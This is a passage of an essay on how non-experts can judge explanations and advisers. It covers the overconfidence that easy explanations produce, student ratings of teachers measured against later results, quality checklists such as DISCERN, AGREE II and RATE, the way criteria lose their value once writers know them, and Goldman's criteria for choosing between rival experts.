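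The first experiment also suggests that people who know little are the most likely to be misled. The students with the lowest test scores overrated their understanding most, and those with the highest scores slightly underrated it, a pattern best known from the work of Justin Kruger and David Dunning. Some of this pattern would appear even if everyone judged their understanding equally well. Scores on a short test depend partly on luck, so the lowest group includes some unlucky students whose view of themselves was more accurate than their score. Still, among the less knowledgeable half of the students, the group a novice would belong to, confidence had no clear relation to knowledge, whether or not they had done the task.

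### A study that did not find overconfidence

Explanations do not always make people overconfident. In *Does watching an explainer video help learning with subsequent text?*, Krebs, Braschoß and Eitel gave 133 students either a short animated video about test anxiety or its script. Some then answered questions about the material. All the students predicted how well they would do in a test, read a ten-page textbook chapter on the same topic and took the test.

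Students who watched the video found the content easier and reported less effort than those who read the script, as one would expect if videos encourage shallow processing. But the video group did not overestimate how well they would score. Among students who had no extra questions, those who watched the video underestimated their scores by about 9 points out of 100 on average, and those who read the script by about 3.

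This comparison is not quite fair, because the students made these predictions before they read the chapter, and reading it must have helped them in the test. But Krebs and colleagues asked again after the chapter, which was the last thing the students read, and those predictions were between 23 and 32 points too low on average. The chapter was much harder than the video or the script, which may have alarmed the students.

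Whether a study finds that people overestimate their understanding also depends partly on how hard its test is. A student who expects 60 percent has underestimated herself if she scores 75, but overestimated herself if she scores 45 on a harder test of the same material. The test's difficulty matters less for Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's result, which compares two groups on the same questions.

The extra questions did not make the students' predictions more accurate either, so working on a task does not reliably fix the problem. The questions did raise the average recall score of students who had watched the video, from 14.5 to 17.6 out of 32. But students who had read the script scored lower with the questions (13.1) than without them (16.4), and Krebs and colleagues could not fully explain why.

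### When an easy text ends the inquiry

How well people think they understood something also affects whether they ask anyone else. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017), Lisa Scharrer and colleagues had laypeople read science articles written either for the public or for experts. After reading the popular articles, they agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own judgement of them, and were less inclined to think they depended on experts.

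It is partly reasonable for people to rely on how well they think they understood a text. They can hardly agree with a claim they do not understand, and a popular article may well be right. But they go wrong when they assume that a subject is easy because the text is easy to read. A journalist makes an article about knee surgery readable partly by leaving out conflicting trials and doubts about how researchers measured pain. A reader who finds the article easy may decide that she can choose between a surgeon's advice and a physiotherapist's by herself, even though she has not seen the evidence on which they disagree.

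The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a more general argument in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021). Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a way to decide when they have thought about a question enough. Nguyen suggests that they decide based on a sense of clarity. When ideas seem to fit together and are easy to explain to others, people take this as a sign that they have understood, and they turn to something else.

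It makes sense to stop inquiring when one feels one understands, as long as that feeling usually comes from real understanding. But someone who wants to stop people from asking questions can produce the feeling without the understanding. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which offer a simple explanation of almost everything, and systems that reduce complicated values to a number. A university ranking lets people compare institutions and defend a choice without having to ask what a good education is. People who stop inquiring because of this false clarity will not find the flaw in it.

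Nguyen recommends being suspicious of ideas that are too satisfying, as people have learned to be of food that is too delicious. It is hard to know how far to take this advice, because good explanations are satisfying too. A novice who distrusted every clear explanation would be left with the obscure ones, which are no more likely to be true. The suspicion seems most useful for subjects on which informed people are known to disagree. An account of such a subject that leaves no questions open is probably missing something.

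A video can also mislead people without anyone intending it to. The people who made the German video about force may have shared the misconception or simplified too much. Viewers like explanations that match their experience, and a platform that promotes popular videos will then show those explanations to more people.

### Student ratings and later results

Averaging many people's feelings about how well they understood can reduce errors particular to one person, but not errors that most of them share. If one student rates a course badly because she had a headache, her rating makes little difference among 200. But if most students prefer a lecture from which they learn less, asking more of them makes the average more precise without correcting the error.

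Student evaluations of teaching are the best source of evidence, because universities have both the ratings and the exam results. The main difficulty is that students usually choose their teachers, so a popular professor's students may do well because keen students chose the class. Some researchers have therefore looked for institutions that assign students to teachers at random.

The United States Air Force Academy randomly assigns students to professors in its compulsory courses, and students with different professors sit the same exams. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Scott Carrell and James West (2010) compared students' results under different professors in the introductory course and in later, more advanced courses. Professors whose students did well in the introductory exam got better ratings, but those students tended to do worse than others in the later courses. Professors with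 more experience and higher qualifications did less to raise introductory marks but more to improve later performance.

The ratings did contain some information about learning, since higher ratings went with better results in the same course. A student who wanted only to pass introductory calculus could have used them, but higher ratings were a bad sign for a student who needed the calculus for engineering two years later. One possible explanation is that some professors teach closely to the exam, which students like, while others make students work harder on ideas they will need later.

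Michela Braga, Marco Paccagnella and Michele Pellizzari found something similar at Bocconi University in Milan in *Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors* (2014). They measured teachers' effectiveness by the later results of students whom the university had assigned to them at random. The more effective teachers got worse ratings from students on average. Ratings also varied with the weather on the day students filled in the forms, which suggests that they partly reflect how pleasant the students found the experience. In classes with many very able students, the ratings agreed better with measured effectiveness. Perhaps these students found demanding teaching less unpleasant, or were better at recognising its purpose.

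Both institutions have unusual students and a fixed sequence of courses, and a single teacher's effect on results a year later is hard to measure. The safer conclusion is only that good ratings do not establish good teaching, since this evidence is too limited to show that bad ratings are a sign of it everywhere.

A larger body of research compares classes that take the same course with different teachers and sit a common exam. In 1981 Peter Cohen combined such studies and found an average correlation of 0.43 between students' ratings of their teacher and the class's exam results. Defenders of student ratings cited this figure for decades. Bob Uttl, Carmela White and Daniela Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of Faculty's Teaching Effectiveness*, re-examined the studies and found that the strong correlations came mainly from the small ones. With only five or ten classes, a strong correlation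 can easily arise by chance, and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds one. The large studies found little or no relation. Once Uttl and his colleagues allowed for this, ratings explained at most 1 percent of the variation in learning.

The two estimates differ in how much ratings would help a student choose the better of two teachers. If ratings and teaching quality jointly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a correlation of 0.43 means that the higher-rated teacher is better about 64 percent of the time. Explaining 1 percent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of 0.1, which means that the higher-rated teacher is better about 53 percent of the time, only slightly more often than if the student tossed a coin.

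Even the optimistic estimate would not justify much confidence in judging an individual teacher by ratings. In *Unbiased, Reliable, and Valid Student Evaluations Can Still Be Unfair* (2020), Justin Esarey and Natalie Valdes simulated a university in which ratings were unbiased, highly consistent and moderately related to teaching quality. More than a quarter of the teachers with ratings in the bottom fifth were still better than the median teacher.

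### What ratings can measure

Students are well placed to report what happened to them, such as whether the lecturer turned up, whether they could hear her and whether she answered their emails. If 60 out of 80 students could not work out what an assignment required, it was unclear to them, even if the lecturer thinks it was clear. The research on algebra teachers suggests that experts are bad at predicting this sort of confusion, so beginners' reports of it are valuable.

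Most rating forms mix questions about things students have seen with questions they cannot answer. A student knows whether she got her essay back within three weeks. But to rate how effective the teaching was, she has to compare what she learned with what she would have learned from somebody else, or guess how well it will serve her next year. The buttons for rating whether an AI system's answer was helpful have the same problem. A user can tell straight away that the answer was confusing or ignored half of her question, but not that its tax advice was correct.

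Low ratings also need interpretation. Students may report confusion because a lecturer explained badly or because she gave them a hard problem on purpose. It helps to ask when they were confused and whether the confusion passed. Students who were lost on Monday but could solve the problem by Friday may have had a good teacher, while those still lost in the week of the exam probably did not.

### A check to run before giving a rating

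A reader can rate an explanation more accurately if she tries to use it first. Suppose she has read an article explaining that a simple thermostat turns the heating fully on when the air around it is colder than the chosen temperature, and off when the air is warm enough. The article seemed perfectly clear, and she closes it and tries three things.

She explains in writing what happens from when she comes home to a cold flat until the heating goes off. Like the people who wrote about locks and zips, she may find a gap, such as being unable to say what makes the heating come on again. Then she predicts whether the flat will reach 20 degrees sooner if she sets the thermostat to 30. The heating is fully on at either setting, so the flat will reach 20 at the same time and carry on to 30, though many people expect it to warm up faster. Finally, she tries to solve a problem the article did not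 mention, such as why the bedroom stays cold when the thermostat hangs above a radiator in the hall. The radiator quickly warms the air around the thermostat, which turns off the heating before the bedroom is warm.

She should close the article first, because with the text in front of her she can copy its phrases and the result will look like an explanation. She should also write her answer down before looking anything up, because most answers seem obvious once seen. If she can do only one of the three, a new problem is probably the best choice, since in Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer's second experiment applying the ideas lowered confidence more than repeating them did.

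The check is better at finding gaps in her understanding than mistakes in the guidance. A student who had watched the misleading video about force could explain without hesitation that the golf ball stops because it has used up its force. To find the mistake, she would need a prediction she could test outside the video. According to the video, an object's force depends on how heavy it is and how fast it moves, so the same ball rolled at the same speed should go equally far on carpet and on a wooden floor. It goes much further on the wood. She could still keep the theory by supposing that carpet uses up the force faster, but she would at least have noticed that the surface matters and that the video had not explained why.

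If she still wants to rate the explanation, she can report what happened when she tried to use it. If she writes that she could not work out why the bedroom stayed cold, the writer has something to fix, and other readers learn more than they would from a three-star rating.

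## Checking the text against general criteria

A novice who tries out an explanation on a new case learns more about her own understanding than about the explanation. To judge the explanation itself, she can look for faults that a careful reader can see in a text on any subject.

Suppose the surgeon gives the woman with the painful knee a leaflet. It says she needs an operation because she has the kind of knee that requires surgery, which only repeats the claim. Page 2 tells patients not to drive for two weeks after the operation, but page 4 tells the same patients not to drive for six. The leaflet says that nine in ten people improve but gives no source. It mentions no risks or alternatives to surgery.

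Only the contradiction about driving proves that the leaflet contains a mistake. The figure without a source may be correct. She knows that every operation carries some risk, so she can tell the leaflet is incomplete without knowing what the writer left out. Someone who had never heard of treating torn cartilage with exercise could easily overlook the missing alternative, just as a reader could overlook the missing warning in the boiler manual. A checklist is most useful for omissions like this because it reminds her to look for what isn't there.

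### Circular explanations

Children can recognise a circular explanation before they start school. In *Why Does Rain Fall?*, Corriveau and Kurkul told 33 children, aged three or five, how two women shown in pictures explained four familiar things. For example, one woman said that it rains because clouds fill with too much water, which then falls to the ground. The other gave the circular explanation that it rains because it is wet and cloudy outside and water falls from the sky. The five-year-olds preferred the non-circular explanations 3.5 times out of 4 on average. The three-year-olds preferred them 2.2 times, about what guessing would produce, but another group of three-year-olds did a little better than chance when the explanations were shorter.

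When both women later gave equally plausible explanations of unfamiliar objects, children of both ages more often believed the one who had explained the rain properly. The five-year-olds even preferred her names for the objects, although someone who knows why it rains does not necessarily know what a citrus juicer is called.

A circular explanation can also make people trust an expert less. In *Trust me, I'm a competent expert*, Clegg, Kurkul and Corriveau (2019) had 131 children choose between a scientist in a lab coat and a girl who knew about shops. At first the five-year-olds sided with the scientist 3 times out of 4. When the scientist gave circular explanations of polar bears, bees and rain, they sided with her 1.8 times out of 4 on average. The seven-year-olds did so 0.6 times, though only eight of them heard the circular explanations.

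In both studies the circular explanations were true, such as saying that bees buzz because that is the sound bees make. Clegg and colleagues point out that the two kinds differed in how much information they gave, not in accuracy. Preferring noncircular explanations therefore helps a child pick the more informative of two true ones, but it does not help her reject a false one, such as that bees buzz because they hum through their noses. The misleading video about the golf ball was also noncircular, since it named a cause, but that cause, the ball's store of force, does not exist.

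### Two checklists for medical texts

Health researchers have turned general criteria into formal questionnaires. One of the best known is DISCERN, which Charnock, Shepperd and colleagues published in 1999 for judging written information about treatment choices. The user gives a text 1 to 5 points on each of 15 questions and then rates it overall. Eight questions cover the text's reliability, including whether it names its sources, gives their dates and admits uncertainty. The other seven cover what the text says about treatments, including how each one works, its benefits and risks, and what would happen without treatment.

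The woman could give the surgeon's leaflet 1 point for sources, 1 for risks and 1 for alternatives without knowing any medicine. DISCERN's question about balance is harder for her. A leaflet with a page on surgery and one line on exercise is unbalanced if the two work equally well, but reasonable if exercise hardly ever helps.

Charnock and her colleagues measured how well different users of DISCERN agreed in their overall ratings, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The expert panel that helped develop DISCERN reached 0.53, people who provided health information for a living 0.40, and members of self-help groups, the users most like ordinary patients, only 0.23. DISCERN's developers also warn that it cannot establish whether the evidence behind a text is accurate, because that would require checking other sources.

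AGREE II (Brouwers and colleagues, 2010) is a tool for appraising clinical guidelines, the documents that recommend treatments to doctors. It has 23 items in six groups, and appraisers score each item from 1 to 7. Most items concern how a committee produced the guideline. The group on rigour, for example, covers whether the committee searched for evidence systematically, explained how it got from the evidence to its recommendations, and had outsiders review the draft. Two other items cover the funder's influence and the members' competing interests.

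AGREE II turns the points in each group into a percentage of the possible range. Four appraisers can give the eight items on rigour between 32 and 224 points in total. If they give 152, the score is (152 − 32) / (224 − 32), or 62.5 percent. The score measures the committee's methods as the guideline describes them, so a committee that searched carefully but didn't report it will get a low score. The committee may also have misread the trials even if the guideline describes a flawless method.

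### Comparing scores with content

Researchers can test whether good scores go with good content if they have another way to assess the content. In a study published in 2000, Kathleen Griffiths and Helen Christensen checked what 21 popular websites about depression said about treatment against guidelines based on research. They also scored the sites on standards of accountability, such as naming the authors, citing sources, disclosing the owner and giving dates. The accountability scores did not correlate significantly with the quality of the content, but sites that belonged to an organisation or had an editorial board did have better content.

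DISCERN did much better in their 2005 study of 24 depression sites. Its scores correlated with the quality of the content at 0.62 when people without mental health training used it, and at 0.80 when health professionals did. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.62 means that, of two sites, the one with the higher DISCERN score has the better content about 71 percent of the time.

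The difference is probably because half of DISCERN concerns what a text says about the treatments. A site can name its author and date without saying anything about depression, but it can hardly describe the benefits and risks of each treatment without covering much of what the guidelines contain. A site also gains points on both scores by covering more material, so some of the correlation may reflect completeness and not accuracy. With only 24 sites, the true correlation for untrained users could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

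The evidence on guidelines is less encouraging. Teryl Nuckols and colleagues (2008) selected five guidelines on musculoskeletal disorders, such as back problems, that generally scored high on the original version of AGREE. They asked a panel of leading clinicians from several specialties whether the guidelines covered common situations and whether the recommendations agreed with the evidence as the panel understood it. The panel considered four of the guidelines only moderately comprehensive and valid, and the fifth invalid overall. Depending on the guideline, the panel judged the content valid for 6 to 50 percent of the topics covered.

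The clinicians can be wrong. A surgeon may call a guideline invalid because it recommends fewer operations than he performs, and a committee that reviewed the trials carefully may know better than he does. Still, a patient who chose among these five guidelines by their AGREE scores would have learned little about which recommendations specialists accept. In 2020 Brouwers and colleagues published a companion instrument, AGREE-REX, with nine items on the recommendations themselves, including whether they suit patients' values and local conditions. It comes closer to assessing whether recommendations are correct, but appraisers need some clinical knowledge to judge several of the items.

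### Judging teachers by watching them

A checklist usually starts with features that sensible people associate with quality, so its criteria look reasonable, but they can still fail. Inglis (2019), in *Evidence in Education*, gives an example from his own university, where Lara Alcock made online "e-proofs" in which a lecturer explained a mathematical proof line by line, with graphics. Students gave them an average of 25.5 points out of 32, colleagues approved, and expert reviewers awarded £80,000 to make more. In one experiment, Somali Roy then gave 49 undergraduates either an e-proof or the same text without sound and graphics. According to Inglis, the research showed that students who used e-proofs remembered less, probably because the lecturer's explanations saved them from working out their own.

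Schools allow a larger test of reasonable-looking criteria, because researchers can compare observers' opinions of a teacher with her pupils' progress. They usually measure progress with a value-added score, which estimates how much more or less her pupils' test results improve than their earlier results would predict. In *Do we know a successful teacher when we see one?* (2011), Strong, Gargani and Hacifazlioglu showed judges videos of teachers with high or low value-added scores and asked them to say which were which. The judges in the three experiments, some of whom had long experience of observing lessons, largely agreed with one another but identified the effective teachers no better than chance.

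In the third experiment, trained observers used an established instrument called CLASS and still did no better than 50 percent. In the first, primary school children were slightly more accurate than any of the adults. Strong and colleagues think the children may have guessed, while the adults relied on something misleading. The adults seem to have judged largely by whether the pupils looked engaged. Coe explains in *Classroom observation* that this is a poor sign of learning, because learning is invisible and pupils can be busy, interested and well behaved without learning anything.

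The judges could therefore agree and still be wrong, like students who all prefer a lecture from which they learn less. Likewise, the agreement figures for DISCERN show how consistently people apply the instrument, but not whether the texts they prefer are correct.

Accounts of the 2011 experiments differ on how badly the judges did. Coe writes that experienced teachers and head teachers scored below 50 percent in both experiments without training, while Inglis writes that the judges scored below 50 percent in all three. These figures deserve little weight because the videos showed only seven teachers in the first experiment and eight in the other two, so one weak teacher with a lively class could mislead nearly all the judges.

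Observation had some value in larger studies. In the Measures of Effective Teaching project, which the Gates Foundation funded, trained observers scored thousands of lessons with five instruments. Inglis quotes an analysis of the project in which the correlations between aspects of teaching and value-added scores ranged from 0.13 for understanding of content to 0.28 for classroom management. On the bell-curve assumption, the teacher with the higher observation score would be the more effective of two between 54 and 59 percent of the time.

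Education Next, an American education journal, describes a study in Cincinnati in which trained observers from outside the school scored teachers against an extensive set of standards, and the scores reliably predicted pupils' gains in maths and reading. J-PAL's *Identifying Effective Teachers in the United States* reports that observations, pupil surveys and earlier gains identified the more effective teachers in six school districts. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Teacher quality* nevertheless claims that observation cannot identify effective teachers. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because a weak correlation can be reliable across hundreds of teachers and still be almost no help to a parent choosing between two.

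The value of good teaching practice may also depend on whether the teacher knows the subject. Waly Wane of the World Bank summarises a comparison of four observation tools, all of which produced scores associated with test results. Good teaching practices were associated with better results among teachers who knew their subject well. Among those who did not, better results were associated with knowing more of the subject and spending more of the lesson teaching. If the same is true of written guidance, clear structure and good examples are useful mainly when the content is right.

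### A rubric built to predict results

Strong and colleagues also found that some CLASS items about specific teaching behaviour did predict effectiveness. Gargani and Strong therefore built a shorter instrument, the Rapid Assessment of Teacher Effectiveness (RATE), and kept only items that were associated with pupils' gains. The final version has six items, each scored on a three-point scale. They cover the lesson objective, how the teacher delivers the lesson, her questions, how clearly she presents concepts, how much time pupils spend on the task, and how well they seem to understand. Raters need about four hours of training.

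Studies published in 2014 tested RATE on videos of maths lessons. In the first, two undergraduates who had never taught used an early, longer version of RATE to rate six teachers. Their scores put all four high value-added teachers above the two low value-added ones.

| Study | Teachers | Raters | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Two undergraduates | 6 of 6 |
| 2 | 8 others | The same two | 6 of 8 |
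| 3 | The same 8 again | The same two, with a revised rubric | 8 of 8 |
| 4 | The same 8 | A professional and another undergraduate | 6 of 8 |
| 5 | The same 8 | Six science teachers, in three pairs | 6 of 8 for each pair |
| 6 | 27, nearly all new | Three research staff | 21 of 27 |
| 7 | The same 27 | The six science teachers | 19 of 27 |

The perfect result in the first study could have been luck. There are 15 ways to choose two teachers out of six, so a guess would be right 1 time in 15, a probability of 0.067. Researchers usually want a probability below 0.05 before they rule out luck, and no result with these six teachers could have been that low.

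Studies 2 to 5 have a different weakness. Gargani and Strong calculate that if five independent pairs guessed, all five would get at least 6 of 8 right only about 1 time in 1,000. But all five pairs watched the same eight teachers, whom the researchers had picked because their pupils' results were far apart. After the third study, the researchers dropped the items that did not correlate with value-added scores and then tested the remaining ones on the same teachers. A rubric adjusted this way can fit the peculiarities of those eight teachers.

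The last two studies are therefore the most informative. The 27 teachers were volunteers, not chosen for being extremely effective or ineffective, and the raters saw only 20 minutes of each lesson. The raters classified 78 and 70 percent of the teachers correctly in the two studies, compared with about half expected from guessing. Yet the correlation between RATE scores and a teacher's long-term effectiveness was 0.38 in one study and 0.11 in the other, so RATE may be better than the older instruments or only about as good. Its developers did all the testing, using only maths lessons.

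Even so, the undergraduates did at least as well with this rubric as experienced judges had without it. This is promising for a novice, who can apply a criterion without knowing the subject if somebody else has already found that it predicts results. Nobody needs to understand why it works, but it will only predict the result it was tested on. A rubric that predicts this year's test scores might favour teachers like those at the Air Force Academy whose students passed the first exam but struggled in later courses.

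DISCERN has more evidence behind it than an untested list, but less than RATE. Its developers chose questions that seemed important, and Griffiths and Christensen later found that higher scores tended to go with better content on one topic. A trial would be needed to find out how patients fare after following a high-scoring text.

### Teaching people to use general criteria

Someone without a checklist may still remember a few general rules. The Informed Health Choices project has tested whether schools can teach them. In a trial that Allen Nsangi and colleagues published in 2017, researchers randomly assigned 120 primary schools in Uganda to teach nine lessons about treatment claims or to carry on as usual. Most of the children were between 10 and 12. The lessons used a comic book and exercises to teach 12 ideas, including that treatments can harm, that one person's recovery does not show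 that a treatment worked, and that a fair test compares similar groups of people.

At the end of term the children took a test with 24 multiple-choice questions. In the schools that taught the lessons, 69 percent got at least 13 right, compared with 27 percent in the other schools. A year later the figures were 80 and 52 percent. The children without lessons had improved more, perhaps just by growing older, but the gap was still large.

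Daniel Semakula and colleagues tested a podcast with parents. Soon after listening, 71 percent passed a similar test, against 38 percent of parents who had heard ordinary public health announcements. After a year the figures were 47 and 40 percent, so most of the benefit was gone. The children had a whole term of lessons and exercises, which may be why they remembered more. Later trials in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda tested ten lessons for older students. Across 244 secondary schools, the pass rate was about 33 percentage points higher in schools that taught the lessons.

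These are large effects for education research, but the project's team designed the tests to cover the ideas in the lessons, so the children who had taken the lessons had an obvious advantage. The trials show that ordinary schoolchildren can learn to recognise a bad reason for believing a treatment claim, but it is less clear whether they later choose better treatments.

A claim can be true even if the reason given for it is bad. If a boy's aunt says that malaria tablets work because she took some and recovered, he should notice that one recovery proves little, but he shouldn't conclude that the tablets are useless. The lessons teach him when to look for better evidence, and he then has to find it or ask somebody who can.

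### When writers know the criteria

A criterion that separates good texts from bad ones may stop doing so when writers learn about it. Suppose that 50 of 100 leaflets are accurate, and that 40 of the accurate ones and 10 of the others list their sources. Of the leaflets with source lists, 80 percent are then accurate. A health service now announces that it will only distribute leaflets with sources, and writers add lists until 48 of the accurate leaflets and 42 of the others have one. Only 48 of the 90 leaflets with lists, or about 53 percent, are now accurate, although no leaflet has become less accurate.

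A missing list is still a warning, because only 2 of the 10 leaflets without one are accurate, the same proportion as before. But only 10 leaflets now lack a list, down from 50, so the warning helps the reader much less often.

Some criteria are more reliable than others because they are harder to fake. Anyone can add a date or a heading called "Risks". A writer who states that 1 patient in 250 gets an infection, and names the trial behind the figure, has either looked it up or risked being caught by a reader who does. Criteria can also improve the texts they are used to judge. Patients benefit if a writer finds out for the first time what happens to knees without surgery, even if he does so only to get a higher DISCERN score.

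RATE could lose its value in the same way. Gargani and Strong tested it on teachers whose jobs did not depend on the scores. If a school paid bonuses for high scores, every teacher could easily start writing the lesson objective on the board, and an observer would no longer learn much from seeing it there. The school would have to keep comparing the scores with pupils' results and drop the items that had stopped predicting them. Developers who train an AI system to score well on a rubric face the same problem.

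The woman with the knee leaflet can't make such comparisons, but she can ask about something the writer did not prepare for. If a revised leaflet has a source list and a paragraph on risks, she might ask the surgeon which sources compared the operation with exercise, and what happened to the patients who only exercised.

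## Judging the adviser instead of the advice

When the woman asks about patients who only exercised, the surgeon could answer by naming a trial, but she can judge the trial no better than she can judge the leaflet. She can more easily find out about the surgeon himself.

The five kinds of evidence about rival experts that Goldman lists are:

1. The arguments each expert gives for his own view and against his rival's.
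2. Whether other experts agree with him.
3. What people who are qualified to judge experts think of him, including the institutions that gave him his credentials.
4. His interests and biases.
5. His past record of being right.

Arguments are hard for a novice to use, partly because a practised debater can look like the better expert. She can also ask who agrees with the adviser, look up his credentials, find out what he stands to gain, and check how his earlier advice turned out.

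### Asking whether other experts agree

Suppose the woman thinks an operation is as likely to help her as not. She asks a fairly reliable surgeon. The probability that he believes an operation would help is 0.8 if it would and 0.2 if it would not. He tells her it would help. He is four times as likely to believe this if it is true as if it is false, so by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, she should multiply her odds by four. They rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.80.

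If a second surgeon of the same kind reaches the same opinion independently, she multiplies the odds by four again and gets 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. But if the second surgeon believes whatever the first one believes, he would agree whether or not the operation would help, so she learns nothing from his agreement and the probability stays at 0.80.

Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show this in general. A second opinion adds something only if the second adviser is more likely to share the first one's belief when it is true than when it is false. Even if he adopts the first surgeon's opinions only 40 percent of the time, she learns nothing from his agreement if he does so regardless of whether they are right.

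| Opinions the woman hears | Odds that an operation would help | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One surgeon in favour | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Two independent surgeons in favour | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| One in favour, and another who copies him half the time and otherwise judges independently | 6 to 1 | 0.86 |
| One in favour, and nine who always copy him | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| The same ten in favour, and two independent surgeons against | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |

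In the last case she should side with the two against the ten.

Two surgeons' opinions are dependent in the sense that matters here when one of them would have agreed even if the other had been wrong. Good surgeons will often agree simply because they both know about knees, which does not make their opinions dependent. Goldman describes two ways for a second adviser to avoid dependence. He can reach his opinion by a separate route, such as his own experiment, or he can listen to the first adviser's reasons, look for objections and find that the objections fail. The woman can encourage the separate route by letting a second surgeon examine her knee before she tells him what the first one recommended.

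A novice may not know how the advisers formed their opinions. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume the opinions are independent until they have evidence against it. Goldman disagrees, because people who work in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. But he thinks a novice can expect some independence among scientists who criticise one another's work. She may be justified in following them if nearly all of them agree, but he thinks she often has no good reason to go with the larger group if they divide more evenly.

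Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects to the principle that dependent opinions add nothing. Goldman illustrates it with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and with a rumour that people repeat without checking. Coady finds these examples unconvincing and argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption.

One reason to doubt the principle is that some people choose well whom to follow. Suppose the woman thinks her surgeon is equally likely to be as reliable as the one above or a bluffer who is right only half the time. His word alone then raises the probability that the operation would help from 0.5 to 0.65. She now learns that her family doctor believes whatever this surgeon says about knees. The doctor sees patients after their operations, and over the years she has come to rely on 90 percent of the good surgeons and only 30 percent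 of the bluffers. The surgeon is therefore 75 percent likely to be a good one, which raises the probability that the operation would help to about 0.73. The doctor's trust is evidence, even though she has no independent opinion about the operation, because she formed her opinion of the surgeon herself.

Goldman's formula gives the same answer in this case, because the woman now has reason to think that the doctor is more likely to agree with the surgeon when the surgeon is right. But she could not have dismissed the doctor's opinion merely because the doctor had copied it. She also had to ask why the doctor follows this surgeon and not another.

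Coady still finds some truth in Goldman's principle and illustrates it with economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people ignore their own information because they can see what others have chosen. For example, two diners happen to pick the restaurant on the left. A third has read a good review of the one on the right, but he sees the two diners and joins them. Everyone who comes later does the same, so the full restaurant reflects the judgement of two people. Coady defends siding with the majority only with qualifications. A large majority is better evidence if its members had some way of finding out that they were wrong.

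### Looking up credentials

Credentials are much easier to find than the opinions of a hundred surgeons. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson ranks people by their likely expertise on a scientific question. From lowest to highest, they are laypeople, people with a science degree in a distant field, people with a doctorate, active researchers, and leaders of the field who have won major prizes or belong to national academies. Anderson thinks anyone can use a simple web search to find out where a person ranks.

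Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement between experts, because examiners pass students who have mastered the methods and accept the basic facts of the field. If he is right, a credential is worth no more than the field that awards it, and a diploma in astrology shows only that other astrologers approve. Eder and Brössel, in an entry on experts for *A Companion to Epistemology*, reply that some credentials require more than agreement, because a doctoral student has to convince her examiners of something they did not already believe. Eder and Brössel also think laypeople can use credentials when the difference between two people is large, but not when it is a matter of detail.

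Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, describes several ways credentials can mislead. Some institutions exist only to make people look qualified, and some professional ratings describe almost everyone as excellent. An adviser may also have a real credential in one subject and offer it as proof of expertise in another that outsiders cannot distinguish from the first. Sometimes the credential is in the right subject but is no longer good evidence that the adviser is reliable. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, mentions Peter Duesberg, who was a famous virologist before he denied that a virus causes AIDS.

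A novice also can't learn much about an adviser's honesty from his credentials. Guerrero separates four things she may want to know: whether the adviser is an expert at all, whether he is more of an expert than somebody else, whether he sincerely believes what he says, and whether this particular statement is likely to be true. A medical degree helps with the first. A qualified surgeon may still recommend an operation because he needs the fee, or because he sincerely overrates the operation he has spent his career performing.

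### Finding out what the adviser stands to gain

Goldman thinks a novice should trust an expert's rival if she has good evidence that the expert is biased, no such evidence about the rival, and nothing else to go on. He cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Thirty-eight percent of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The difference does not prove that the companies bought their results, since they may mostly sponsor research on drugs they expect to do well. Either way, a reader learns little from a company-sponsored analysis that reaches no unfavourable conclusion, because 95 percent of company-sponsored analyses reach none.

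An adviser's interest doesn't always make his opinion worthless, and it can make the opinion more informative when he advises against that interest. Suppose a surgeon who earns money from operations recommends one to 90 percent of the patients who need it and 60 percent of those who don't. If a patient thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she needs an operation, his recommending it should raise her estimate to only 60 percent. But if he advises against it, she should raise her estimate that she doesn't need it from 50 to 80 percent, because he advises against operations for 40 percent of the patients who don't need one and only 10 percent of those who do.

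The woman with the painful knee cannot choose an adviser with no financial interest, because the surgeon earns money from operations and the physiotherapist from exercise sessions. Guerrero thinks this is the usual situation. Almost everyone who sells a service knows more about it than the buyer and wants her to buy it, so she gains little when the seller discloses an interest she already knew about. Experts also want prestige, power and recognition for their own theories, and no disclosure form lists all these motives.

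Changing what the adviser gains can be more useful. Guerrero's examples include a lawyer who receives a fee only if the client wins. He also tells a story about officials who had to make sure that China Southern Airlines' computers could handle the date change on 1 January 2000, and who were to be in the air at midnight. Such arrangements work only if both sides can observe the result. They can go wrong if the result is a poor measure of what the client wants, as when a company ties its managers' pay to the share price and the managers mislead investors to raise it.

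### Looking at past results

Goldman thinks an adviser's past record may be the best evidence a novice can get. She can sometimes check it without help, for instance by seeing whether the cars a mechanic repaired now run. An adviser who repeatedly picks the right answer out of thousands of possible ones probably isn't guessing.

Many advisers have no such record, or none that a client can find. Grundmann points out that historians and mathematicians seldom make predictions that anyone could check later, and that scientists often confirm predictions in ways that laypeople cannot follow. Eder and Brössel answer that a record can also include proofs and discoveries. Other experts can use such a record, but it does not help a novice who cannot recognize a genuine proof.

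People who are good at a task may not give better advice on it. In *Tips From the Top*, David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2022) examined whether the best performers also give the best advice. People said they would prefer advice from top performers. The researchers then had people play a word game and write advice for later players. Across the studies, which had 8,693 participants, advice from the best players helped no more than advice from the others. Players who received it thought it had helped them more, even though nobody had told them how well their advisers had played. The best players had written more advice, and the recipients apparently took the amount as a sign of quality.

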